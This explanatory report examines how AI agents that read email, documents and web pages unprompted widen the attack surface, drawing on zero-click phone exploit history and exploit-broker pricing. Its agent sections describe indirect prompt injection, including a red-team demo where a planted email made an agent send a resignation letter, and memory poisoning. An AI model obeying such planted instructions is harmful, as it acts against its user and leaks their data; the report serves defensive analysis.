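# How unprompted reading of email, documents and web pages changes the threat model for AI agents

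## What changes when an AI agent reads incoming content without being asked?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as email, a browser or files, to carry out tasks. An agent told to move a dentist's appointment to next week can look in the calendar, find a free hour and write to the practice, while a plain chatbot would only draft the message. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more strictly, as a system that takes in information from its environment, keeps track of where it is over many turns, makes and carries out plans, and changes things outside itself through tools or other agents.

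In the simplest use of a language model, a person decides what it reads, for example by pasting in a contract or asking for a summary of a web page. Agents now also read email, documents and web pages that no person has opened or asked them to read, which this section calls "unprompted processing". Outsiders write much of this material, so software with access to a person's accounts can read a stranger's email before that person has looked at it.

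### Basic terms

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, how they can reach it and what stands in their way. A family choosing locks for a house has one, though it is usually unspoken. They expect an opportunist who tries the back door, not a team with cutting gear. If the neighbourhood changes, the right locks may change too, even though the house is the same.

The attack surface is every part of a system that an outsider's input can reach. For a house, that means the doors, windows and letterbox, but not the safe in the cellar. For an email account, it includes every message anyone sends to it.

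An exploit is a working method of using a flaw. If a padlock springs open when struck in a particular place, the weak spot is the flaw, and knowing where and how hard to strike is the exploit. A zero-day is a flaw that the maker does not know about or has not yet fixed, so a careful owner with a new, recommended padlock is as exposed as anyone else.

Attacks also differ in how much the victim has to do. A one-click attack requires a single action, such as opening a link in a text message about a parcel, which gives the victim one chance to be suspicious. A zero-click attack requires no action, so a message can compromise a phone while its owner is asleep.

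Indirect prompt injection is the attack specific to agents. An attacker places instructions in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to review unread emails, one of which is from an attacker, and the agent forwards the user's tax documents to that attacker. The attacker manipulates only the agent, without deceiving the user or compromising the browser or mail program.

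The word "exploit" fits prompt injection a little loosely. A padlock maker can redesign a weak part and a phone maker can repair faulty code, but prompt injection works because models do not reliably separate a user's instructions from instructions in the material they read. OpenAI compares the problem to scams aimed at people and expects that nobody will ever fully solve it.

The attack surface is also unusually large. OpenAI lists emails and attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and arbitrary web pages as places where a browser agent may encounter hostile instructions. Chu adds that a language model without memory or tools only turns one input into one output, while an agent also has stored memories, plans, tools and sometimes other agents to work with, each of which gives an attacker another target.

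### Three ways content reaches an agent

The simplest way for an agent to take in content is requested reading, in which the user points it at an item or a batch of items. The user chooses the moment and is probably at the screen when the answer comes. But a user who chooses a batch doesn't choose each item in it. Someone who asks for a summary of forty unread emails has not looked at any of them and sees only the request and the summary.

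In background retrieval, the agent fetches material it decides it needs while working on another request. OpenAI published a demonstration of how this can go wrong. It had trained a language model to search for attacks on the agent in its Atlas web browser, and this automated attacker planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, followed its instructions, and sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply. OpenAI found this attack in its own testing and used it to harden the product, so the demonstration shows what was possible but isn't evidence that customers were harmed.

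The user in that demonstration chose when to make the request but not what the agent read to fulfil it. Someone asking for an out-of-office reply has no reason to think about a stranger's email. Some products show part of the retrieval afterwards. In a security paper on connected apps, OpenAI says that Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature for longer investigations, fetches outside material as a request needs it and cites its sources. A reader can check those citations, but only after the model has read the sources.

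In arrival-triggered reading, an incoming item starts the agent, so the sender chooses when it runs. The clearest published example is Dots, the personal agents that OpenAI launched in September 2026. Reynar (2026), in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for*, quotes OpenAI on how its own staff use them with Slack, a workplace chat service: "A bug appears in Slack, and dots immediately start investigating." Earlier that year, OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) described shared team agents that can respond to messages and keep running while the team is away. A person may see nothing until such an agent reports back or asks for permission.

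A timer can also trigger the agent's reading, instead of the sender's message. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that Dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations. ChatGPT Pulse, an earlier OpenAI product, worked somewhat like this. It did research on its own and delivered updates based on the user's chats, email and calendar (Axios, *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you*, 2025). Neither the user nor the sender picks the exact minute when a timed check runs, but the sender can reasonably expect the agent to read the message eventually.

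For email, this timed review is better documented than an immediate response. OpenAI's example of an immediate response involves a bug report in its own company's chat, which is quite different from an email sent by a stranger. The timing makes only a limited difference, because once a user has connected a mailbox, a periodic review is enough for the agent to read an email the user has neither opened nor noticed.

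### One email, two readers

Take an ordinary email that seems to come from an accountant's office and asks for a copy of last year's tax return. It passes through five stages: delivery, reading, interpretation, action and report.

With a human reader, delivery is the only stage that involves no decision by the recipient. The mail provider's filter lets the message through or diverts it. The recipient then sees the sender's name and subject line, and can delete the message without opening it. If she opens it, she interprets what it says, and may notice that the address is new, remember that the accountant already has the return, or ring the office to ask. To act, she must find the file, attach it and press send, and she can stop at any point. She doesn't need a report afterwards, because she knows what she did and has a copy in her sent folder.

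Each point where she could have stopped is a human checkpoint, where a person must open or approve something, or could notice something, before harm is done. None of them is very reliable, and people do send documents to impostors. But an attacker has to get past all of them in turn, with the same person watching throughout.

When an agent reviews a mailbox in the background, email is delivered as before, but the agent opens messages itself, possibly in the middle of the night, without a person first glancing at the subject line. The agent must also work out whether an email is information for its user or an instruction to itself, with nobody there to notice an odd address.

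What happens next depends on whether the agent has an outward channel, meaning any way to send data or act outside the user's own systems. Dots do their background reading with read-only tools, so the email should not be able to cause a reply at that moment. Reading can still lead to action later. Reynar relates OpenAI's story of an early tester whose Dot noticed that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. The product is meant to work this way, but a hostile email would have to take the same route, from unprompted reading through the agent's own judgement to a single request for approval.

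An agent can act on content long after reading it. Chu describes a document that an agent picks up in a routine web search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory, and weeks later the agent behaves differently in an unrelated session. Anyone looking for the cause at that point would have little evidence to work from.

Approval is therefore the main checkpoint left once the agent has begun. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the launch announcement for its personal agent, promises that Muse asks the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. A second program, the Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet and consults the user when it needs permission. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) likewise mentions a separate check before Dots act and rules that users can set. Automatic checks like these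 may well stop attacks, but they are human checkpoints only if they end by asking a person.

The person who answers that question is also in a weaker position than the woman with the tax return, who had read the email. Someone approving an agent's draft may see only the draft and not what prompted it. OpenAI advises Atlas users to check that the action is correct and that any information it would share is appropriate. It also warns against broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because that much freedom makes it easier for hostile content to steer the agent.

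Many users will now first learn that the email existed from the agent's report. Muse keeps a full record of what it has done and what it plans to do. A user who checks the plans in time could step in early, but the record of completed actions can't undo the sending of a tax return. In OpenAI's resignation demonstration, the missing out-of-office reply would have been a clue, but only after the agent had sent the resignation letter.

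Before any email arrives, the user decides what the agent may touch, a checkpoint that human readers never needed. Muse users choose whether it can only read their mail or also send on their behalf, and OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* tells users that they choose what a Dot does on its own and can pause it at any time. These settings may be the most effective control a user has, but the user chooses them once, for all future messages, without having seen any of them.

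### How many people use such agents

Background reading of this kind reached a mass market in autumn 2026. OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September for subscribers to its more expensive plans. On 2 December it opened them to the $20-a-month Plus plan; they had previously required a $100 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). The same release brought Dots to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Depending on the accounts a user connects, a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases.

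OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, among the plans that include Dots. They are enabled by default, so each employee can create a personal Dot unless an administrator has opted out. The announcement's examples show how much the product depends on reading without being asked. In one, a Dot catches an unexpected rise in an internet bill. In another, it notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper.

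Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up the company's Muse agents since 8 September, and that a quarter of them used Muse daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200. Zuckerberg also named connecting Muse to email and calendars among its popular uses (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, InternetUA).

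The number of accounts overstates active use. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal Meta data from some weeks after the launch, which showed that more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million used it in some way. Roughly a million people therefore used Muse in a given week without prompting it. None of these figures counts connected mailboxes, which would be the most useful number here. Even so, an attacker who writes to addresses at random no longer needs much luck to reach an inbox that an agent reads.

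### Surface, cost and checkpoints

How much unprompted reading changes the threat model depends on three quantities. One is the reachable surface, which combines the share of an agent's reading that outsiders can write with what the agent can do after reading it. This surface is very small for an agent that reads only its user's own notes, and large for one that reads all incoming mail and can also send mail. A change of settings can move a user from one case to the other.

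A successful attack takes money, skill and time, including what the attacker spends on failed attempts. Sending an email takes almost none of these, but writing one that works against a current agent, with its maker's defences in place, may take a good deal more. The total determines who is able to attack.

The remaining human checkpoints are the points between delivery and harm at which a person could still intervene. Both the number of checkpoints and what the person can see at each one matter. An approval request that shows the original email next to the proposed reply gives the user much more to judge than a bare request to confirm, though each counts as one checkpoint.

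## How did messaging apps become open to attacks that need no click?

Phones processed strangers' messages unprompted long before AI agents did. By the time a notification appears on a locked screen, the phone has decrypted and unpacked the message, and may have downloaded an attachment and drawn a preview. All these steps run code on data the sender chose. App makers added many of them so that the owner wouldn't have to tap or wait, and the code that performs them makes up the phone's zero-click attack surface.

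### What happens before the notification

When someone sends a link through iMessage, Apple's messaging service, the recipient's phone processes data supplied by the sender before the recipient touches the phone. Groß, of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, traced the steps in 2021. The sender's phone renders the web page, packs its title, description and picture into a file, and uploads that file to Apple's servers. The recipient's phone downloads, decrypts and unpacks the file, then builds the preview that appears in the notification.

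The risky part is usually a decoder, the code that turns a compressed file back into a picture or a sound. A decoder reads in the file how big each piece will be and reserves that much memory. If its programmers forgot to check for an impossible size, data can spill into neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can sometimes shape the spill so that the phone runs the attacker's code. Researchers call this memory corruption, and most of the flaws in this section are of this type.

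Each convenience feature lets a stranger's message reach more of this code. To show a preview, the app has to decode the picture. Format detection identifies a file by its contents so that a mislabelled photo still opens, but it can also pass a file to decoders that the app's designers never considered. Search requires the app to index messages in advance, and transcription requires it to decode the audio. Google Project Zero attributes recent growth in the attack surface to AI features for searching and understanding messages, because quick results often depend on decoding attachments before the user opens them. Calls carry a similar risk because the phones have to agree on technical details before anyone picks up.

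### Six iPhone exploits in five years

Forensic work on victims' phones provides a long record of such attacks. Much of it concerns NSO Group, which sells its Pegasus spyware only to governments. By 2022 Amnesty International and Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, had examined more than 1,000 devices through their contacts in civil society and found traces of Pegasus on hundreds of them. O'Cearbhaill and Marczak (2022), in *Exploit Archaeology*, searched the phones' logs for program names unique to Pegasus, and then for signs of how it had got in. They identified six distinct zero-click exploits against iPhones, in use since at least 2017, and another against WhatsApp on Android.

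They also estimated how long each exploit worked against fully updated phones. For each version of iOS, Apple's phone software, they counted from the first attack they know of to the release of the next version.

| iOS version | Way in | Known use, including attempts | Days of exposure for fully updated phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | iMessage | July to December 2017 | Too little data |
| 11 | Apparently Wi-Fi calling | January 2018 to January 2019 | Too little data |
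| 12 | iMessage | March 2019 to July 2020 | 75 |
| 13.1.3 | Photo sharing | October 2019 to September 2020 | 10 |
| 13.5.1 to 13.7 | Attachment previews in iMessage | July to December 2020 | 14 |
| 14 | Images in iMessage | January to November 2021 | About 131 |

The figure for iOS 14 is rough. O'Cearbhaill and Marczak included one week in which they saw no attacks, and they counted 27 days for one version although the dates they give span about 20. But the real exposure may also have been longer, because they could examine only some of the victims' phones and NSO may have sold the same exploit to other customers earlier.

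After Apple released iOS 13.2 in October 2019, O'Cearbhaill and Marczak found no zero-click exploit in use against fully updated iPhones for at least eight months, and NSO's customers apparently had to use links that the victim must open. Earlier in 2019, Project Zero had investigated iMessage, built a zero-click chain and reported the flaws to Apple, which then hardened that part of the system. O'Cearbhaill and Marczak suspect that those repairs also broke NSO's exploits, though they can't be sure without NSO's code. Losing an exploit was probably expensive, since the exploit broker Zerodium had offered up to $1.5 million for an iPhone chain of this kind as early as August 2017. If their suspicion is right, two teams had independently found the same weak area, which suggests that a phone has fewer usable ways in than the amount of code on it would imply.

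Updates also helped individual victims. One Azerbaijani journalist had an iPhone 6, which could not run iOS 13. NSO's customers infected it repeatedly over 17 months, until the journalist installed an iOS 12 update with the fix. The phone stayed on iOS 12 for another year and was not successfully infected again, apparently because NSO saw little reason to build a new exploit for an old system.

The WhatsApp attack arrived as a video call, and the victim did not have to answer it. WhatsApp fixed the flaw in April 2019 and notified more than 1,400 people whom NSO's customers had targeted over a short period that spring. O'Cearbhaill and Marczak later examined the Android phone of a dissident's relative and found crashes that point to the same attack in July 2018, almost nine months before the fix. Victims have very little to notice beyond a missed call from an unfamiliar number, which is easy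 to forget.

### BlastDoor, FORCEDENTRY and BLASTPASS

In iOS 14, released in 2020, Apple moved most of the handling of incoming iMessages into a separate program called BlastDoor. Apple wrote much of it in Swift, a programming language that prevents most memory corruption, although some steps still call older code. BlastDoor also runs in a sandbox, which restricts what it can reach. It cannot make outgoing network connections, can access almost no files and has no access to hardware drivers, which had been a frequent source of flaws. An attacker who takes over BlastDoor therefore gains fairly little access and needs another flaw to escape the sandbox.

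Apple also slowed down exploits that work by trial and error, crashing the message program repeatedly until an attempt succeeds. iOS 14 lengthens the wait after repeated crashes, up to 20 minutes, so an attack that once took minutes would take hours or half a day. Groß thought the changes were probably close to the best Apple could have done while keeping old messages working. NSO's exploit for iOS 13 no longer worked on iOS 14, but Groß could not tell which change had stopped it and thought the exploit might only need some re-engineering.

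NSO was using a new exploit by January 2021. Citizen Lab, which named it FORCEDENTRY, captured a copy that an attacker had used against a Saudi activist, and Beer and Groß analyzed it. The exploit got in through a minor feature that Apple had added to make GIFs, the short animated images popular in chats, loop forever instead of playing once. Before a message appeared, a program outside BlastDoor copied each GIF and changed the loop setting in the copy.

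To make that copy, the program used a general image library, which identifies a file's format from its contents rather than its name. A feature for looping GIFs therefore let anyone who knew the victim's phone number or Apple username send files to more than 20 image decoders. Beer and Groß estimate that this exposed hundreds of thousands of lines of code. NSO's exploit used a memory corruption flaw in the code for a compression method from the late 1990s, which office scanners once used to keep their PDFs small. Looping a GIF doesn't require that code, and hardly anyone would send a file compressed this way in a chat.

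Apple fixed the flaw on 13 September 2021. Over the next six weeks it also shortened the list of formats the program would accept and, in iOS 15, moved GIF decoding entirely into BlastDoor. After those changes, attackers could no longer have used the same route to reach a flaw in another of the rare decoders.

Two years later, NSO's customers were exploiting a faulty image decoder inside the BlastDoor sandbox. In September 2023 Citizen Lab reported a zero-click attack on an employee of a civil society organisation based in Washington, whose iPhone ran the latest iOS. The exploit, BLASTPASS, arrived as a pass for Apple's Wallet app, the kind of file that holds a boarding pass or a concert ticket, with a malicious image inside it. Beer, in *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, concluded from samples and crash records that BlastDoor itself had decoded the image, contrary to an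 early theory that the pass had carried it around the sandbox.

The attackers then had to get out of BlastDoor. Beer thinks an encrypted final stage very likely contained a way to do this, but he could not recover the key. He also received crash records from phones attacked in November 2023, two months after the patch. Two of the records strongly suggest that the image could reach the same decoder through the Messages app, outside BlastDoor.

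Beer also found a smaller lapse. The software that previewed passes inside BlastDoor processed strangers' files before Apple's ordinary Wallet code did, but it accepted incomplete passes that the Wallet code rejected. It also accepted images in formats that passes should probably not contain.

Beer concluded that isolating programs from one another "can only take you so far". Isolation makes an exploit chain longer but does not necessarily reduce the amount of code a stranger can reach. A longer chain still helps, because each extra step takes the attacker more effort and gives the defender another place to break the chain. But NSO was evidently able to put in that effort, and a stranger could still reach the faulty decoder despite BlastDoor.

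### Automatic transcription on the Pixel 9

In January 2026, Google Project Zero published a complete zero-click exploit chain against Google's Pixel 9 phone. The team built it to answer phone makers and other researchers, who had asked whether flaws in Android's decoders could be exploited in practice, and whether only the best-funded attackers could do it. The chain shows what an attacker could have done, but does not document attacks on customers.

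Google Messages, an Android texting app, transcribes incoming voice messages before the user does anything with them. On the Pixel 9, another program decodes them too, apparently to make them searchable. Both programs could use every audio decoder on the phone, including one from Dolby for film and television sound formats. Android phones have no built-in way to record in those formats, so a genuine voice message would almost never need the Dolby decoder. Even so, anyone who could send the phone an audio message could reach it.

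The chain needed only two flaws. Memory corruption in the Dolby decoder let the team run code inside the restricted process where Android decodes media. They then used a flaw in a driver, the software that lets programs use a piece of hardware, to take control of the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system, so controlling it gave them control of the phone.

One researcher found the audio flaw in less than two days, after the team had spent about three weeks studying the decoder and setting up tools. Another found the driver flaw in less than a day, with an analysis tool that had taken about four weeks to develop. The team estimates that the audio exploit took eight person-weeks and a basic version of the driver exploit took three weeks.

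In total, the chain took about 18 weeks of work, or 11 without the preparation, much of which the team expects to reuse. The two days are a small part of that, and they exclude the time the team had spent earlier reviewing other audio decoders, with mixed results. Project Zero's members do this for a living, so most people would need far longer. Even so, the team was surprised by how little work the chain took, and thinks that many attackers already have the same capability.

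The attack was easier partly because some protections were missing or ineffective. Standard Android limits the requests the media process can make to the kernel, but the Pixel 9 lacked that limit. The team thinks it would have added at least a person-month of work to the audio exploit. Android also randomizes the kernel's location in memory so that attackers can't predict it, but this had no effect on Pixels because of a problem developers had known about since 2016. If the randomization had worked, the driver exploit would have taken about six weeks longer, and the team might not have attempted it.

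Apple devices use the same Dolby decoder, but with an extra check on memory limits that is added automatically by the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a program). Project Zero had not managed to exploit the flaw on a Mac or an iPhone. This is probably the clearest comparison in the case, because the faulty code was the same and one fairly simple precaution accounted for the different outcomes.

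Phones went unpatched for months after Project Zero reported the audio flaw to Dolby on 26 June 2025. Dolby's first fixes reached ChromeOS, Google's laptop system, on 18 September, but the Pixel developers told Project Zero that they received theirs only on 8 October. A week later Project Zero made the flaw public, as its disclosure policy requires. Samsung was the first phone maker to patch it, on 12 November, 139 days after the report. Pixel owners got the patch on 5 January 2026, 82 days after the flaw became public. The driver flaw was also public and unpatched throughout those 82 days, so anyone could read about both halves of the chain.

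Low severity ratings explain part of the delay. Android at first rated both flaws "Moderate". It gave the audio flaw that rating because the media process is restricted, and the driver flaw because an attacker would already need to be inside a process with access to the driver. Each flaw was rated lower because of an obstacle that the other removed. Samsung rated the audio flaw "Critical". Dolby told customers that on other types of device the flaw usually made the media player crash or restart, but Project Zero pointed out that this is true of even the worst memory corruption. Android has since decided to rate future audio flaws of this type "Critical".

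### A second phone, and a call on WeChat

In May, Google Project Zero (2026) reported building a second chain, for the Pixel 10, with much less work than the first. The researchers found it fairly straightforward to adapt the audio exploit. The Pixel 10 doesn't have the driver used in the earlier chain, so they looked at a new video driver by the same developers. They found a serious flaw in two hours and wrote a full exploit for it in less than a day. Google patched the driver 71 days after the report, the first time an Android driver flaw reported by the same researcher had been patched within 90 days. The chain works only on phones without the January 2026 update, but an attacker who had built the first version in 2025 could have adapted it to the newer phone within days.

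AI has since further reduced the work these attacks take. In September 2026 the security company Calif demonstrated an attack on the Chinese messaging app WeChat using a call that the victim did not have to answer. Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) shows an Android phone calling an iPhone and taking over its WeChat account while the iPhone is still ringing. The iPhone then does the same to another Android phone. An AI system found the flaw, a memory corruption bug in WeChat's code for calls. Calif says finding the bug and writing the first working exploit took about two days, and making the attack spread from phone to phone took another week.

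Calif's timeline is a little longer. Its engineers learned of the flaw on 23 July and finished the first exploit on 30 July, but WeChat had banned the team's accounts for four of those days, so the two claims are compatible. Capelouto (2026), in *US firm alerts WeChat to AI hacking tool*, also reported that Calif had used AI models to find the flaw. WeChat's owner, Tencent, blocked the exploit for all users before Calif published, and Calif has withheld the technical details. Specialists chose the target and decided how to test it safely, so the work doesn't show that a beginner with AI could do the same.

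The caller had to be on the victim's friend list. WeChat, like many messaging apps, gives contacts more access than strangers. According to Calif, an attacker can get past this restriction by first taking over a single friend's account.

### What is known about the CoreGraphics flaw

On 28 September 2026 Apple patched CVE-2026-86950, a memory corruption flaw in CoreGraphics, the part of its systems that draws images and PDFs. FORCEDENTRY had also used a flaw in CoreGraphics, but in different code. Press coverage soon linked the new flaw to WhatsApp, though the evidence for that link is much weaker than the evidence for the flaw itself.

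Apple has said that a flaw in CoreGraphics could let an attacker run code on a device when it processes a malicious file. Apple also knows of a report that someone may already have used the flaw against a few chosen people whose devices ran software older than iOS 27, and it called that attack "extremely sophisticated". Meta's product security team reported the flaw (Kovacs, *Apple Patches Zero-Day Linked to 'Extremely Sophisticated Attack'*, 2026). The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws the next day and gave federal agencies until 2 October to install the fix. In October Apple extended the fix to older devices (The Hacker News, *Apple Backports Fix for Exploited CoreGraphics Flaw to Older iPhones and iPads*, 2026).

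On 30 September, Calif demonstrated the flaw with a PDF that crashes unpatched devices. Its test program called the same thumbnail code that apps use to preview a received attachment, so the flaw is on the kind of code path that zero-click attacks need. Calif published a full record of the crash for the Mac but not for the iPhone. It did not turn the crash into a working exploit, and it never had the attackers' file.

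WhatsApp's role in the attack is an inference. The Hacker News' *Apple CoreGraphics PoC Emerges as WhatsApp PDF Checks Hint at Possible Delivery* (2026) describes how Calif compared two recent versions of the app. The newer one checks PDFs for suspicious fonts and stops processing them automatically if it finds any. Calif calls this circumstantial evidence that the attack came through WhatsApp, which is fair, but Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could also have added the check as a precaution after finding the flaw some other way. Calif's original post also suggested that WhatsApp could deliver such a PDF when the victim opened a chat from a trusted contact with automatic downloads on, but Calif later removed that sentence.

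Even that version required the victim to open a chat, so it would not strictly have been a zero-click attack. The severity score in *CVE-2026-86950* (2026), a page in the security company Intruder's flaw database, is also for an attack that needs some action by the user. Such scores are often based on a brief description, so this one doesn't rule out a zero-click route. As of 1 October 2026, though, neither Apple nor Calif had published evidence of how the file reached its victims.

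### Making the surface smaller

The cases suggest that a designer should begin by listing everything the device processes before its owner acts, and all the code that this processing can reach. Items are easy to miss. Apple's list for iMessage would have included GIFs, but perhaps not the scanner format that FORCEDENTRY used. As far as Google Project Zero knows, Google's automated testing for the Pixel did not cover the Dolby decoder. Project Zero wants phone makers to repeat the exercise whenever they add a feature, since AI features in particular can enlarge the attack surface without anyone intending it. O'Cearbhaill and Marczak think a systematic effort could work, because a zero-click attack needs a path that runs remotely, without help from the victim and preferably without alerting them, and there may not be many such paths.

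Once the list exists, rarely used formats should come off it. The Dolby decoder could stay on the phone for people who open a film but be unavailable to automatic transcription. An attacker would then have to persuade somebody to open the file, and the owner would lose almost no convenience. Phone makers did something similar with an older feature that let an incoming network message open a web page in the background. NSO may have used that feature around 2013, and most newer phones ignore such messages.

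Apple's Lockdown Mode, introduced in iOS 16 for people at high risk, goes further by blocking invitations to shared photo albums and, according to O'Cearbhaill and Marczak, messages from unknown contacts. They think it may have disrupted some of the NSO chains they studied. Apple presumably made it optional because most people would miss those features. The WeChat case also shows that blocking strangers doesn't stop attacks sent from a friend's hijacked account. This approach is harder to apply to AI agents, because hostile instructions can be written in ordinary language, which agents have to read.

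Whatever remains on the list needs isolation, and the quality of that isolation varies widely. On the Pixel 9, the media process ran in a sandbox but could still reach a vulnerable driver, so the team needed only one more flaw to take control of the whole phone. Google's threat analysts have found attackers using 16 different flaws in Android drivers since 2023. BlastDoor can't access most drivers, which removes many ways to escape the sandbox. Project Zero also recommends testing such protections before every release, since the Pixel 9 lacked a restriction that was part of standard Android and worked on several other phones the team tried.

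## What do exploit brokers' prices show about attacks that need no click?

A zero-click attack on a phone takes a lot of skilled work, about 18 weeks for the Pixel 9 chain. Exploit brokers buy secret exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments, and several brokers publish the prices they offer. In 2024 one of them offered $5 million to $7 million for a chain that takes over an iPhone without a click. The difficulty of an attack is only one of the factors that affect these prices.

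### How a broker works

A researcher who finds a serious flaw in a phone can report it to the maker, which may pay a reward and will normally fix the flaw. The researcher can instead sell it to a broker, which wants the flaw to stay open. Brokers typically sell to government agencies or private organisations without informing the maker, as SecurityWeek noted in a report on the Russian broker Operation Zero. Until the flaw is fixed, everyone who owns the same phone is exposed.

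*Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) explains that a zero-day exploit is valuable because people assume that only the supplier and the customer know about it. Customers generally can't inspect an exploit before buying it, presumably because inspecting it would reveal the flaw. Sellers can't wait long to sell, since an exploit may lose its value at any time while it is on the market.

Leaked contracts show how buyers and sellers handle this risk. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of about 150 prices, draws partly on a 2015 leak from Hacking Team, a spyware company. Hacking Team bought one exploit for $45,000, paying half up front and the rest in two monthly instalments, which would have let it stop paying if somebody fixed the flaw. The deal was non-exclusive, so the seller could also sell the exploit to others. Hacking Team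 paid $80,500 for exclusive rights to an exploit against a different program. Exclusivity is worth paying for because each additional customer increases the chance that someone will notice the attack. Brokers who only arrange a sale take a commission, which two people in the trade put at about 15% to 17%.

Once the flaw is public, the trade calls the exploit an n-day. It loses most of its value to a customer whose targets install updates, but still works on devices without those updates. TrendAI, the enterprise business of the security company Trend Micro, found sustained demand for n-days among criminals between January 2023 and January 2026.

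### Public offers since 2015

Zerodium, which closed in 2025, was the first broker to publish a full price list. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* traces its early offers, and the computer security team for the European Union's institutions, CERT-EU (2019), recorded Zerodium's September 2019 list. The figures for Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, come from TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* and SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*.

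| Date | Broker | Target | Highest public offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | iPhone, remote takeover | $500,000, or $1 million in a temporary promotion |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | iPhone, remote takeover | $1.5 million |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | iPhone or Android, full chain | $3 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | Android, zero-click | $2.5 million |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | iPhone, zero-click | $2 million |
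| 2023 | Operation Zero | iPhone or Android, full chain | $20 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | iPhone, zero-click | $5–7 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Android, zero-click | $5 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Phone, zero-click by SMS or MMS | $9 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Safari, one-click | $2.5–3.5 million |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | Chrome, one-click | $2–3 million |
| August 2025 | Advanced Security Solutions | Smartphones | $20 million |

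Brokers' offers have risen a great deal, but not in proportion to the difficulty of the work. Operation Zero raised its offer from $200,000 to $20 million in a single announcement, although phones had not suddenly become a hundred times harder to attack. The company cited "high demand on the market". It also said that the end user was a non-NATO country, so part of the increase may be what a Russian broker has to pay to attract researchers who could sell elsewhere.

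Better defences probably explain some of the other changes. When Zerodium began paying more for Android exploits than for iPhone exploits in 2019, CERT-EU suggested that Android's security was improving and that the release of Android 10 had also raised the price.

TrendAI compiled the price lists that were public in early 2026, and the most recent one from a broker was Crowdfense's 2024 list. All the offers in the table therefore predate the advances in AI described below.

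### The premium for needing no click

Crowdfense offered roughly twice as much for a zero-click attack as for a one-click attack. Its price list is the best evidence of what avoiding a click is worth, because one buyer set all the prices together. For the iPhone, Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for a zero-click chain and half that, $2.5 million to $3.5 million, for a one-click chain through Apple's Safari browser. For Android, the zero-click price was between 1.7 and 2.5 times the price of a one-click chain through Chrome.

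These products differ in more than whether they need a click. The one-click chains begin in a browser, while the zero-click chains begin in services such as iMessage, WhatsApp or RCS, the successor to SMS, so a researcher has to find flaws in different code behind different protections. The access gained can also differ. Crowdfense wants its browser chains to end with raised privileges on the phone, and Zerodium's top Android price also required persistence, which lets the attacker keep control after a restart. Buyers probably pay some of the premium for stealth, since a victim who receives a suspicious link can pass it on to a researcher.

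Other comparisons on the same list give quite different results. The $9 million offer for chains sent by SMS or MMS is 2.6 to 4.5 times the one-click prices. On desktop computers, Crowdfense offered $1 million for a zero-click chain against Windows but $1.5 million for a Chrome chain, even though an attack through a browser needs the victim to open a page. Crowdfense's customers may have more use for a Chrome exploit, but whatever the reason, those two prices must depend on more than whether the attack needs a click.

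The premium can also change without any technical event. In a single announcement in September 2019, Zerodium raised its prices for zero-click attacks on WhatsApp and iMessage and lowered its price for one-click attacks on the iPhone. Paganini (2019) quotes the company's explanation that the changes were "in accordance with market trends".

### Offers compared with sales

A broker's public offer is the most it says it will pay for the best possible product, and it also serves as advertising. Confirmed sales are rarer and for much lower prices. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists court-confirmed and disclosed sales. The highest price it lists for a single exploit chain is $900,000, which the FBI paid in 2016 for a way past the passcode of an iPhone 5C in its possession. That year Zerodium was offering $1.5 million for an attack that worked remotely.

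Operation Zero paid far less than its $20 million headline offer for eight exploits it bought from Peter Williams, a former general manager at the US defence contractor Trenchant. Williams stole them from the company and sold them for $1.3 million in total, or about $162,000 each. The sale is poor evidence of what Operation Zero would have paid for a complete zero-click chain, because nobody has disclosed what the exploits attacked, some may have been only parts of a chain, and stolen goods rarely fetch the full price.

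The compilation gives a rule of thumb that brokers pay 30% to 70% of their advertised maximum, but cites no source for this range. Hacking Team paid 80% and 63% of the seller's asking price in two purchases, but these figures can't test the rule, which concerns brokers' advertised maximums.

In *What Is a Bug Worth?*, Casey Ellis (2026), the founder of the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, argues that a flaw has no price of its own. Ellis treats its value as what a particular buyer expects to gain from it, minus the costs of finding it, building and maintaining the exploit, risking exposure and losing value over time. In 2007, for example, the researcher Charlie Miller described trying to sell a Linux exploit to the US government. One agency offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a specific version of Linux and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000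 for it.

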